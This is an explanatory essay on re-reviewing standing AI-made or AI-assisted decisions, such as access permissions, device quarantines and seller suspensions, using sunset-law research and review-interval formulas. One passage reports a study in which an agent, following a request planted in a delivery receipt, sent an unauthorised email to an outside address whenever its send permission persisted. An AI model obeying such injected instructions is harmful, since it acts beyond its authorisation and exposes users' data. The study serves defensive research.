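# Periodic re-review of standing decisions made by or with AI systems

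## What a standing decision is and how it goes out of date

A standing decision, such as permission to open a database or the suspension of an online account, stays in effect until someone or something ends it. Public authorities have made such decisions for centuries and have ways to revisit them. For example, licences expire, and parole boards hear the same prisoner again after some years. AI systems now make or recommend many standing decisions, often within seconds, and a decision that was right in January can be wrong by June without anyone having looked at it again. A re-review is a new assessment of whether a standing decision should continue, change or end, and periodic re-reviews happen on a schedule.

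Most of what an AI system produces does not need periodic re-review. A chatbot's answer to a tax question may be wrong, and the reader may act on it, but the system does not reuse the answer, and the next person who asks gets a new one. By contrast, a contractor's permission to open a database continues without anyone reconsidering it, because the database only checks whether the contractor's name is on a list, and the name stays there.

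German law makes a similar distinction. *Fachliche Weisungen § 48 SGB X* (2018), staff guidance from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), defines an administrative act with lasting effect as one that creates or changes a legal relationship meant to last, as opposed to a one-time order or prohibition. An ongoing unemployment benefit counts, and so does a decision to withdraw one. A refused application does not, presumably because the applicant can apply again.

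The same distinction appears on a scale of seconds. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested language models inside applications that keep applying the latest answer until a newer one arrives, such as a call-centre tool that must pause its recorder while a customer reads out card details. OpenAI's model Astra, at a low reasoning setting, gave the right answer 99.9% of the time when the test ignored timing. When the test counted how long each answer stayed in force, Astra's score fell to 49.5%, mostly because answers that had been right were out of date. Lin and Wang calculate that a system that never errs but always reacts late has a correct decision in force for a share 1 − KL/T of the time, where K is the number of times the right answer changes, L is the delay after each change and T is the whole period, provided the delay is shorter than the gaps between changes. The formula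 also applies to slower decisions. If the right answer about a permission changes twice a year and its owner reacts 60 days late each time, the permission is wrong for about a third of the year, even though every decision about it was correct when made.

### A contractor, a laptop and a seller

A company hires a contractor for six months to move its customer records to a new system, and the contractor needs access to the database that holds them. An AI agent reads the request and recommends approval, a manager decides, and ordinary software carries out the decision. Microsoft tried a similar division of labour to review such access later. Its Access Review Agent scored each person's access by fixed rules, using signals such as recent sign-ins, employment end date and a recent job change. A language model then wrote a short justification for the human reviewer, who made the final choice. Microsoft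 withdrew the preview in March 2026, citing customer feedback.

When an employee opens a malicious file on a laptop, a security system can decide alone to cut the laptop off from the network, and carry out that decision itself. In an incident that Microsoft describes at the direct-selling company QNET, its Defender software detected an attack at 09:23:20, chose isolation at 09:25:02 and had the device off the network at 09:25:28, before any analyst took part. Defender releases the device automatically after a time, but a quarantine without automatic release lasts until somebody remembers to lift it.

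Someone sells second-hand clothes on an online marketplace. A moderation model classifies one listing as counterfeit and suspends the whole account without human review. A person might look at the case later, but only if the seller complains.

The contractor's access is a grant, a standing decision that gives its subject something, while the quarantine and the suspension are restrictions, which take something away. The line between recommending and deciding is less firm. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, warn of officials who press the final button on a result they have practically no means of checking. If the contractor's manager has forty requests to clear before lunch and no time to check the agent's recommendation, the agent has in effect made the decision.

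### Four ways of being wrong

A decision may be wrong from the start, as when a model misreads a photograph of a seller's genuine sandals and judges them fake. Thred, citing the BBC, reports such complaints from sellers on the resale app Vinted, and *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports them from Facebook and Instagram users. Strict thresholds reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. Microsoft requires 99% precision for the verdicts that trigger its automatic isolation of machines, which implies that about one verdict in a hundred wrongly identifies a machine as compromised.

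A stale decision, by contrast, was right at first and no longer is. One cause is a change in the facts. A technician wipes the laptop and reinstalls its software, but the quarantine stays after the reason for it is gone. With a grant, the same delay can do serious harm. In February 2025 a Washington contractor that served more than 45 federal agencies fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting. Over the next few hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime* reports that the company had already cut off Sohaib's access, but Muneeb's still worked.

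The rule may change while the facts stay the same. Suppose the marketplace had correctly suspended the seller for offering used cosmetics, and a year later it allows them. The suspension may now be out of date. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit counts a new statute or regulation as a change of this kind, but not new internal instructions. A marketplace cannot use that limit, since all its rules are internal. It has to decide whether a relaxed policy applies to people it suspended under the strict one. If it never considers the question, the relaxed policy will in practice not apply to them.

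Finally, the need may end, as when the contractor finishes the migration in month four. This is also a change in the facts, but it deserves separate treatment because the usual checks miss it. The contractor still works for the company, has still passed the background check and has broken no rule, so a reviewer who rechecks the original conditions will find all of them satisfied. An expiry date does not fully solve this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a security token can remain valid after the task it served is complete.

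In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that granting a simulated AI agent permissions more carefully did not reduce the number it kept after it stopped needing them. They simulated 12 workflows in which an agent uses storage, communication and cloud tools, and at each step they counted the permissions it could use but did not need. One permission available at one step counts as one unit. Agents with every permission in their domain carried, on average, 91 units that the task never required. Limiting agents to the task's own permissions removed all of those, but the number of units left over after their last use stayed at 13, even when the agent received each permission only when it first needed it. Only withdrawing permissions after every step brought that number to zero, which was guaranteed because the simulator knew in advance what each step required.

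The same researchers ran a small live test with the language model Qwen2 7B as the agent on a single email task. After the agent sent its one approved message, it received a planted delivery receipt containing a request to send another message to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where its permission to send persisted after the approved step, and in none of the three where the permission ended with that step.

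A decision that was wrong from the start should be handled differently from one that went out of date, even if both have to be withdrawn. Rennert (2016), in *The Protection of Legitimate Expectations under German Administrative Law*, written when he was president of Germany's Federal Administrative Court, argues that authorities must carefully separate these two reasons for withdrawal. In German law, an authority "retracts" a decision that was unlawful from the outset and "revokes" a lawful one because circumstances have changed. The remedies differ outside the law too. If the seller's suspension was wrong from the start, the marketplace owes the seller something for the lost months and should check which other sellers the same error affected. If the suspension went out of date in May, nothing before May needs to be put right.

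Distinguishing a decision that was wrong from the start from one that went stale requires dates. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit gives the example of an open-ended benefit notice that is posted on 3 September and legally arrives on the 6th. The recipient's circumstances change on the 5th, a day before the notice legally arrives, so it counts as wrong from the start. Lin and Wang would call the equivalent case stale, because they ask whether the answer was right for the evidence the model read, even if circumstances changed before the answer took effect. Either convention can work, but an organisation needs to pick one, and to know both the date of the evidence and the date the decision began to apply.

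Discovering an old fact is also different from a new event. The Akhters' employer fired them after learning of Sohaib's felony conviction, and both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. If the company gave them access after that, that decision may well have been wrong from the start, and the firing then changed the facts as well. Similarly, if a better model interprets old evidence differently and the new interpretation is correct, the first decision was wrong when it was made rather than out of date.

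### Why stale grants stay quiet

An organisation that relies on complaints to find its outdated decisions will hear about restrictions but almost never about grants. A suspended seller loses income from the first day and has every reason to complain, and an employee whose laptop is quarantined will call the help desk within the hour. A contractor who still has access to a customer database after finishing the work has little reason to report it, since the access does the contractor no harm and might be useful later. The customers are the ones at risk, and they don't know the access exists.

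*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes the build-up of unneeded permissions to the fact that granting a new one is easier than revoking an old one, especially as people change roles. One of its examples is a break-in at Microsoft through an old test account that had gathered elevated privileges over the years, which gave the attacker far more access than a test account should have.

Removing a grant, on the other hand, can draw objections, because people come to rely on what they have received. Rennert cites the holder of a building permit who has already begun construction. German authorities may revoke a benefit only where a statute allows it, and if they do so because circumstances have changed, they must compensate people for what they lost by relying on it. Database access rarely raises claims that serious, but reviewers still face some pressure to leave permissions in place,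 since nobody reacts when a stale one stays and removing one that somebody still uses brings an angry call.

Restrictions also tend to outlive their reasons, though they are usually challenged at least once, whereas a grant may never be. Most complaints come soon after the decision. A seller who protested in March and lost has little reason to try again in September, even if the rule has changed since, and some people never find out how to protest. Decision-makers also have a reason to leave restrictions in place, because whoever lifts a quarantine takes the blame if the attacker returns, while keeping it burdens someone else.

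### Re-review, appeals, monitoring and retraining

A re-review is a check of whether a decision is right under present conditions, and nobody has to request it. An appeal is a request from the person affected, typically to check whether the decision was right at the time. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit requires its offices to check on their own initiative whether a lasting decision still holds. Once they learn of a relevant change, they must lift the decision for the future, whether that helps or hurts the recipient. They test whether the agency would have to issue the same decision again under present conditions, and this test is useful for any re-review.

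Monitoring a model's accuracy evaluates the system as a whole rather than individual decisions. Galetta and Hofmann insist on the same distinction in law, between the legality of an automated system and the legality of each decision that officials make with its help. Bad decisions may indicate a fault in the system, but a sound system can also produce them. Suppose a moderation model suspends 10,000 accounts in a month and is right about 98% of them. That may be an excellent rate, but it leaves 200 accounts wrongly suspended, and the average doesn't identify them. It also doesn't show when a suspension that was correct that month later goes out of date.

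Retraining is the easiest of these to confuse with re-review, because it often follows the discovery of mistakes. Say the marketplace retrains its model on those 200 errors and accuracy rises to 99.5%. The new model would approve the seller's sandals, but the marketplace runs it only on new listings, so the seller's suspension and the retired model's other decisions all stay in force. Running the new model on the old cases would be a form of re-review if somebody then acted on the disagreements between the two models.

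A re-review can start on a date fixed in advance. The review interval is the time between scheduled reviews, and the default outcome is whether the decision lapses or continues if nobody acts on the review date. A trigger is anything that starts a re-review sooner, such as a request from the person affected or a new fact. Someone is more likely to connect a new fact with the decision if there is a decision record, which stores the evidence, reasons, dates and model version. The record can include a watch condition, which is written when the decision is made and describes an event that would undermine it. For the contractor, it might read "the migration is complete". The discovery of a fault in a model, test or rule calls for a batch re-review of every decision that relied on it. An AI agent may also raise a flag, a notice that a decision may be stale, but the decision stays unchanged until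 someone with the authority to change it reviews it.

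## Expiry dates: what happens when nobody acts

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) traces the device to the founding of the United States. The Constitution lets Congress fund the army for only two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would require legislators to debate the need for an army at least every two years and to vote on it in front of their constituents.

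A review clause also requires officials to re-examine a law, but the law stays in force whatever they conclude, and even if they never do the review. US law, for example, requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecommunications companies in every even-numbered year and determine whether competition has made them unnecessary. A rule found unnecessary still binds the companies until the Commission repeals it.

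If nobody acts, a decision with a sunset clause lapses, while one with a review clause continues. For example, "Access ends on 30 June unless the manager renews it" is a sunset clause, and "The manager will review access on 30 June" is a review clause. If the manager is on holiday and misses the date, access ends under the first clause and continues under the second.

Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) gives an extreme example of a rule that continued by default. From 1264, the University of Oxford made everyone taking a Master of Arts degree swear never to be reconciled with a man named Henry Symeonis. Somebody proposed dropping the oath in 1651, but the university kept it without giving a clear reason. It abolished the oath in 1827, when nobody could say what it was for. In 1912, an archivist worked out that Symeonis had killed a student in 1242. Because the oath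 continued by default, nobody had to explain why it was worth keeping, even when the university considered the 1651 proposal.

Many sunset laws combine an expiry date with a review. In Texas, an agency nearing its expiry date first evaluates itself. Staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then examine its performance and costs, and after public hearings the commission recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing it. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. An executive order of April 2025 applied a similar idea to US energy regulations. According to the law firm Jones Day, in *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* (2025), existing rules were to get an expiry date one year away, and new rules a date at most five years away. After public comment, agencies may extend a rule five years at a time, as often as they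 think appropriate, so a rule can in principle last indefinitely.

Expiry can also depend on a test. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a conditional sunset, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. After a good result, the law can continue automatically or still need a vote. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes tying major US regulations to periodic cost-benefit reviews, starting with a pilot study.

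### Why the default matters

Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, since it can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. This default matters because legislating takes effort, and blocking a repeal takes less effort than passing a law. Whoever likes the default outcome can get it by doing nothing. Temporary laws don't necessarily take more work overall. Their supporters have to win a second vote, but their opponents have little reason to fight for the repeal of a law that is about to end anyway.

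Gersen thinks expiry dates suit decisions that are likely to be mistaken at first, while those likely to be right are better made permanent. By that standard, there is more reason to put an expiry date on a suspension that a model issued in seconds, with no human reading the case, than on one that an investigator decided on after a month.

Gersen's own case study is less encouraging. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers warned that they could no longer cover terrorism, and Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. The law took more than a year to pass, and by then the private market had recovered a good deal. The expiry date did make Congress review the programme, which it renewed with higher thresholds and a new expiry date. But under Gersen's theory, insurers should also have been candid at the first hearings, because they knew they would have to come back. Instead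 they presented terrorism as uniquely hard to insure, and did not emphasise that private insurers had long needed government help with natural disasters too. Gersen concludes that a short term made sense when so little was certain, but that many of the possible benefits never appeared.

### Do expiry dates end anything?

*Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) examined temporary laws in the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Most of those in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always extend them, according to Bar-Siman-Tov's summary for Oxford's law faculty, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. The summary also reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. An expiry date can therefore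 end a law, but the study's findings on whether it leads to better laws went against the theory that legislators use the trial period to learn.

Poor preparation may be part of the reason. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari (*The political turmoil*, 2020) that Knesset members sometimes receive the data on the morning they debate an extension. The wording of 68 temporary laws also left their end dates unclear.

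American states tried sunset laws on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and by 1982 thirty-six states had some form of sunset review. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws under review, or 21%. Ohio accounts for 79 of these because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%. Alaska, Connecticut and Arizona ended none in 38 reviews.

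*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) reports that earlier researchers blamed the renewals on political inertia, which sunset laws were supposed to overcome. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had given up their reviews, partly because of cost, lobbying and the small number of agencies closed. But a body that is renewed may still have been properly reviewed. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 sunset reports read by Baugus and Bose, seven boards or laws were renewed with significant changes or recommendations, five were renewed without them, two were abolished and one decision was put off. A reviewer who finds a body useful but badly run has done the job, even though the result is counted only as another renewal.

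The best-known figures on savings come from Texas. A Nevada legislative committee studying other states' sunset laws estimated that Texas saved $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009 and spent $28.6 million on reviews, or $27 saved for every dollar spent. The Knee Regulatory Research Center puts the total since 1985 at $1.1 billion and the return at $17 per dollar, but does not say who calculated it. Its total includes a forecast $135 million in savings from the 2024–25 round over the following five years. Baugus and Bose also report a comparison by Jonathan Waller, who found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Both results could be right, because the Texas savings come to less than $30 million a year, which is too little to show up in a comparison of whole state budgets.

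In the 2025 article that accompanies their data, Jones and Quandt used about 60 years of state records to test whether sunset provisions affect the whole economy. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that GDP per person rose by about 27% within ten years of a state adopting them. The abstract of their published data gives 59.8%. Both figures are hard to believe, because reviews outside Ohio ended only about one board or law in nine, and the estimate shrank once the researchers excluded poorly matched states. When they instead compared each state with a weighted blend of other states, only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* urges states to adopt sunset provisions.

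Their account of when sunsets work is more useful than the size of the estimate. The gains came early, as the first reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies, and tapered off after about five years. By then agencies had learned how to survive a review. For sunsets to work, expiry also has to be a real prospect. Cicero Institute's *New Research* explains that new administrative rules in Tennessee expire within a year unless the legislature explicitly renews them. Quandt recommends a vote for every renewal and no automatic extensions. The same presumably holds for access permissions, since few will ever lapse if a manager can extend 400 of them with one click.

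### Harsh measures that people accept because they are temporary

Expiry dates may also do harm by making a harsh measure easier to adopt. Someone who would reject it as a permanent rule agrees to six months, and then an extension seems natural. Bar-Siman-Tov's team found Knesset members saying openly that they would oppose a law as a permanent measure but could support it as a temporary one. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that legislators should not use temporary laws merely to overcome opposition. A marketplace might similarly let its model suspend sellers on weaker evidence because each suspension lasts only a month.

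Time-limited bills pass more often than permanent ones. Underhill and Ayres cite a study of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009, in which 13% of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of those without. But sponsors choose which bills get a limit, and those bills may differ in other ways. Underhill and Ayres therefore ran an experiment in autumn 2019, in which they gave each of 1,639 American adults a description of one proposed health law. The law either had no expiry date, lapsed after five years unless Congress renewed it, or lapsed after five years unless the health department certified that it worked.

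Overall, neither type of expiry date significantly changed support. Only the conservative laws gained support, mainly because liberal participants became more willing to back them, while conservatives became no more willing to back the liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres conclude that liberals compromise more readily, but the content of the laws could also explain the result. One conservative law required many recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to work or volunteer to keep it, and the other raised the penalties for possessing drugs. The liberal laws expanded Medicaid and legalised supervised drug injection sites. The expiry date therefore raised support for the laws that imposed burdens but not for those that provided benefits, which is consistent with the objection. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of harshness from that of politics,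 and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, tested a much harsher measure, the use of physical force in interrogating terrorism suspects. They ran three online experiments with Jewish Israelis in 2016. In the first, 60.2% approved of the measure when it was new and temporary, and 55.0% when it was new and permanent, but the 241 people who saw a new measure were too few to establish a difference of that size. In the second, 53.3% approved of it for six months and 52.6% with no time limit. An expiry date on its own therefore made little difference to approval.

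An expiry date had more effect as a compromise. In both experiments, about 11% of those who had refused the measure accepted a shorter or temporary version when the researchers offered one. In the third experiment, people saw all the options together, and 43.8% chose a temporary measure, 17.5% a permanent one and 38.7% none. Those who wanted a temporary measure tended to pick the shortest period on the list. When the list began at one year, 32.5% chose one year, but only 12.6% did so when six months was also available.

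The clearest effect appeared when the measure came up for extension. In the first experiment, 59.2% of participants approved the measure when it was new, but 74.8% approved it when it was already in force, although the researchers told them nothing about whether it had worked. Whether it had been in force for six months or five years made no significant difference. Legislators may behave differently from the members of the public surveyed, but the result fits the history of emergency laws.

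Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and by 2020 the Knesset had extended it every year since. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Knesset first let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days, then extended the power until January 2021. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set about half of its powers to expire at the end of 2005. It renewed most of them in March 2006. When the act lapsed in 2015, Congress reversed the lapse within days. Motsenok and colleagues also cite case studies in which legislatures often extended counterterrorism laws without further deliberation. But the US ban on certain assault weapons ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it, and most of Israel's temporary laws expired too. The objection that legislatures routinely renew expiring powers seems strongest for security measures, where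 a legislator who lets a power lapse may get the blame for the next attack.

An expiry date limits only how long a measure lasts, and the harm may last much longer. Bar-Siman-Tov gives the example of a two-month law under which the state cuts off thieves' hands. By contrast, a one-month driving ban really is milder than a lifetime ban. A seller's suspension is somewhere in between, since a month without sales in December may put a small seller out of business. A model should therefore need evidence as strong for a temporary suspension as for an open-ended one. Because people approve extensions so readily, the German employment agency's test of whether the marketplace would suspend this account today is especially useful. Motsenok and colleagues similarly suggest making extensions demanding, so that they feel like new decisions.

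### Stop orders and reminders in hospitals

Hospitals face the same choice with urinary catheters. A catheter stays in until somebody takes it out, and the longer it stays, the more likely an infection becomes. With a reminder, staff are alerted that the catheter is still there, but it stays in unless they act. An automatic stop order makes removal the default, so keeping the catheter requires a new decision. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, guidance updated in 2022, cites a systematic review in which reminders, stop orders or both reduced the rate of these infections by 53%. Because that figure combines the two methods, it doesn't show whether changing the default works better than a reminder.

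The case for removal by default depends more on how little harm a mistaken removal does. If a patient still needs the catheter, staff will usually notice within hours and can put it back, which is unpleasant but seldom does lasting harm. The guidance describes a randomised trial of chest-surgery patients with epidural pain relief. Some had the catheter out the next morning, and others kept it for as long as the epidural was working. Patients in the early group waited longer before they could empty their bladders properly, but they did not need a new catheter more often. *Current Approaches on Nurse-Performed Interventions to Prevent Healthcare-Acquired Infections* reports on a review of 99 trials with 12,241 participants, which found fewer infections after earlier removal. Patients whose catheters came out late at night were also less likely to need them back than those whose catheters came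 out early in the morning.

### Choosing a default for each decision

The default matters only when nobody acts, and either default will sometimes be wrong. Let p be the probability that the decision ought to end on its review date, because it is out of date or was wrong from the start. Let L be the harm from a mistaken lapse and C the harm from a mistaken continuation, each counted until somebody notices and corrects the mistake. The expected harm is (1 − p)L if the decision lapses by default and pC if it continues. Lapse is the better default when p is greater than L/(L + C).

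Suppose that ending the contractor's access to the customer database by mistake costs $300 in delay, and that leaving it open by mistake costs $3,000 on average, mostly because of a small chance of a serious breach. Lapse is then the better default if the chance that the contractor no longer needs the access is above about 9%. At the end of a six-month contract, the chance is much higher. A mistaken lapse harms the contractor and the project, but the contractor notices at the next login and can have the access back the same day. Customers can't get their data back once somebody has copied it. The access should therefore lapse when the contract ends, ideally after a warning a week or two earlier. If the work ends in month four, the expiry date still limits the unneeded access to two months.

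Some grants do more harm when they lapse. If a nightly backup program loses permission to read the database, nobody is there to notice the failed login, and the company may not find out until it needs a backup. A doctor who loses access to patient records at three in the morning notices at once, but can't wait for an office to open. Lapse can still be the right default for such grants if the backup program raises an alarm when it fails and the doctor has emergency access. Without those safeguards, the access should continue while the system keeps asking its owner for a decision.

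Whether the seller's suspension should lapse by default depends on whose losses the marketplace counts. Suppose that another month of mistaken suspension costs the seller $600, and that a mistaken return costs buyers $200 in counterfeit goods. Letting the suspension lapse is then the better default if the chance that it should end is above 25%. But the marketplace itself loses only its commission on the seller's sales, say $30. If it counts that $30 instead of the seller's $600, but still counts the buyers' $200, it will keep the suspension in place unless the chance is above 87%. This may be one reason so many suspensions have no end date.

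Once the seller's losses are counted, a suspension that a model issued over a single listing should lapse unless a person confirms it. The listing can stay down, and the marketplace can check the seller's new listings before they appear, which further limits the harm if the lapse is a mistake. But if a seller took money from dozens of buyers and sent nothing, the suspension should continue until somebody has reviewed it, because those buyers may never recover their money.

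Letting the laptop's quarantine lapse by default is dangerous. Suppose that returning an infected machine to the network costs $50,000 on average and an unnecessary quarantine costs $500. Lapse would be the better default only if the machine were at least about 99% certain to be clean. A contractor's need for access tends to fade with time, but malicious software on an untouched laptop will still be there next month. A mistaken release would also harm everyone else on the network, and nobody can undo it once an attacker has copied files or moved to other machines. A mistaken quarantine harms one employee, who will complain and can borrow another laptop in the meantime.

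The quarantine should therefore continue by default, but then its review date is as easy to ignore as a review clause. Something else has to happen when the date passes. The system can alert a named technician, then the technician's manager, and keep alerting them until one answers. As with a conditional sunset, the quarantine can also end once a technician has wiped the laptop or a check has found it clean. The check should not rely on software running on the laptop, because an attacker who controls the laptop may control that software too.

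Microsoft's Defender automatically releases an isolated machine after a set time. This can help because some of the verdicts are wrong, and a small company might otherwise have an important machine cut off for days with nobody who knows how to reconnect it. But automatic release is safe only if somebody investigates before the time runs out. An attack late on a Friday at a company with no weekend staff could resume when the isolation ends.

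Some machines have no safe default. If a hospital's security system isolates the server that holds patients' drug records, every hour offline puts patients at risk, but reconnecting the server could bring down the rest of the network if it is infected. The hospital needs somebody on call who can decide that same night.

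## How long to wait between reviews

The contractor's access can end with the contract, but many standing decisions have no natural end date. A permanent employee may need the customer database for ten weeks or ten years, and the company has to decide when to check whether they still do. Frequent reviews take staff time, but infrequent ones leave outdated decisions in force for longer. Engineers face the same choice with machines that can fail without anyone noticing, such as emergency generators, and most of their mathematics also applies to decisions.

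### The interval formula

Suppose decisions become stale at a constant rate r per day, and a stale decision does h dollars of harm per day until a review finds it. A review costs c dollars and always reaches the right answer. If it reverses the decision, a correct one replaces it, and the next review follows T days later.

Reviews then cost c/T per day. The chance that a decision goes out of date between two reviews is about rT. This can happen at any point in the interval, so the decision stays wrong for T/2 days on average before the next review. It is therefore wrong for a share rT/2 of the time, which is also what Lin and Wang's formula gives for a delay of T/2 after each change. The total is

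cost per day ≈ c/T + hrT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(hr)).

Say a review takes half an hour of a manager's time and costs $40, and r is 0.001 per day, so about 31% of decisions go out of date within a year. If unneeded access to the customer database does $20 of harm per day on average, mostly through a small chance of a breach, the best interval is about 63 days. For a less sensitive system, where the harm is $2 per day, the best interval is 200 days. The total cost is about $1.26 per day for the database and $0.40 for the other system.

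Because of the square root, the interval changes more slowly than the harm. Quadrupling the harm halves the interval, and the database needs review only about three times as often as a system with a tenth of the harm. Cheaper reviews also shorten the interval, again by a square root. If an AI agent could do the manager's review for 40 cents, the best interval for the database would fall from 63 days to about 6.

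The formula also works with rough estimates. An interval twice or half the best length raises the total cost by only 25%. Reviewing the database every 90 days instead of every 63 raises it by about 6%, so a company that prefers to review access once a quarter loses little.

*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives the same square-root rule for machines and lets the failure rate change with age. In its example, the machine becomes more likely to fail as it gets older, so the rule puts the first inspection at 114 time units and then shortens the gaps to 81, 76 and 73. This schedule costs less than half a percent more than the exact optimum.

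When rT is not small, the approximation overstates how long a decision stays wrong. The error hardly matters for the database, where an exact calculation gives 65 days instead of 63, or for the less sensitive system, where it gives 215 instead of 200. But it matters a great deal when the harm is very low. At four cents per day, the formula gives a review every 1,414 days, while the exact answer is never to review. A fresh decision stays right for 1/r days on average, so even a review that is certain to find a stale decision saves only h/r dollars. Here that is $40, the same as the cost of the review.

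Changes may also come in bunches. If most people move between departments each January, a single review in February is more useful than several spread evenly over the year. Some harm happens too fast for any scheduled review to prevent. The Akhter brothers did their damage within hours of losing their jobs, so their employer needed a trigger that cut off all access at the moment of dismissal.

### The first review should come early

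The formula assumes that every decision is right at first. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about 8–9% of the company's actions against posts and other content were mistaken. Account suspensions may have a different error rate, but 10% is reasonable for an example.

Suppose that a marketplace suspends 1,000 sellers, 100 of them wrongly, and that a review catches 70% of the wrongful suspensions and reverses no correct ones. The review lifts 70 suspensions and confirms 930, of which 30, or about 3%, are wrong. If a second review also catches 70% of the remaining errors, 9 of the 909 suspensions left are wrong, or about 1%.

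Most of the errors are there to find on the first day, so waiting costs more at the beginning than it does later. On day t after a decision or review, the expected harm of waiting another day is h(w + rt), where w is the share of decisions that were already wrong at the start of the interval. A review is due when this harm reaches the long-run cost per day of the best schedule, which is hrT. The gap before that review should therefore be

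T − w/r.

With a harm of $2 per day, the first review is due after 100 days instead of 200. The next gap is 168 days because 3% of the confirmed decisions are still wrong, and the gap after that is 190 days. The gaps then approach 200 days as the original errors disappear.

The suspended seller in the earlier example loses $600 a month, or $20 a day. At that rate T is 63 days and w/r is 100, so a person should first review the suspension on the day the model issues it. The next reviews follow after 31 and then 53 days.

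These numbers depend on each review catching 70% of the errors that remain. But a later reviewer may miss an error for the same reason the first one did, for example because nobody can tell from the photograph whether the sandals are genuine. Checking the same photograph again then achieves little, so it would be better to wait a few days for the seller to send an invoice.

Kaio and Osaki find the opposite pattern for machines that start in working order. When an inspection has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a failure, their schedule waits about 20 time units before the first inspection and about 8 between later ones. The first wait is longer because a new machine is known to work, whereas an inspected one may have a failure that the inspector missed. The case for an early first review therefore depends on how likely the decision was to be wrong when it was made.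 It is strong for a suspension that a model issued in seconds and much weaker for one that followed a month's investigation.

### When a review does more harm than good

Real reviewers also reverse decisions that were right. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong at the time of the review, s the chance that the review catches a wrong one, and f the chance that it reverses a right one. Let A be the harm that a correct reversal prevents and B the harm that a mistaken reversal causes. The review does more harm than good when

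(1 − p)fB + c > psA.

Suppose that A and B are equal, that the review costs nothing, and that it catches 70% of the wrong decisions but also reverses 5% of the right ones. The review helps only if more than 6.7% of the decisions are wrong. The first review of the 1,000 suspensions helps, since it corrects 70 mistakes and makes 45 new ones. If the marketplace immediately reviewed the remaining 885 suspensions again, it would correct 21 mistakes and make 43. It should wait about a month, until enough more of them have gone out of date.

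This condition limits how often cheap AI reviews are worth running. At 40 cents a review, the interval formula gave about six days between checks of database access. In that time, about six of 1,000 correct decisions go out of date. A reviewer with the error rates above would catch four of them and wrongly remove access from 50 people who need it. Even if reviews were free, the company would have to wait more than two months after a start with every decision correct for them to do more good than harm. An agent can still check more often if it only flags cases for a more careful reviewer to decide. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out exact schedules for tests that make mistakes and take time, but the condition above is enough to rule out the worst schedules.

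The two kinds of mistake seldom cost the same. In the earlier contractor example, leaving access open by mistake cost $3,000 and removing it by mistake cost $300, so the same error-prone review is worthwhile if at least 0.7% of such permissions should end. For the laptop, an unnecessary quarantine cost $500 and a mistaken release $50,000, so the review would be worthwhile only if at least 88% of the quarantined machines were clean. Quick, fallible reviews are therefore good enough for access permissions, but quarantines need a method that almost never releases an infected machine, such as wiping the laptop first.

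### Schedules that adapt

A fixed interval does not adjust to what earlier reviews found. Several recent papers let the interval vary, and all of them recommend more frequent checks at first, but for different reasons, only some of which apply to standing decisions.

Ai, Barbalho and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Smart, Not Often*, studied when to recompute the answer to a large planning problem, such as a delivery route, when each computation uses resources. Recomputing helps after conditions change. It also helps while they are stable, because the planner has collected more data, but this benefit shrinks over time. Ten more observations greatly improve a plan based on ten but barely change one based on a thousand. The researchers prove that a lower bound on the best recomputation times has increasingly long gaps during a stable period, and their trained scheduler also spaced out its recomputations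 until conditions changed. If recomputing uses enough resources relative to the loss it prevents, they find it best to compute a plan once and keep it, just as some decisions are not worth reviewing.

On one set of facility-placement problems, the scheduler recomputed about 15 times, compared with 63 times for a fixed timetable and 55 for a method that responded to every detected change. Its total losses, including the penalty for recomputing, were 12% lower than those of the better alternative. Across all eight sets of problems, the advantage ranged from 2% to 17%.

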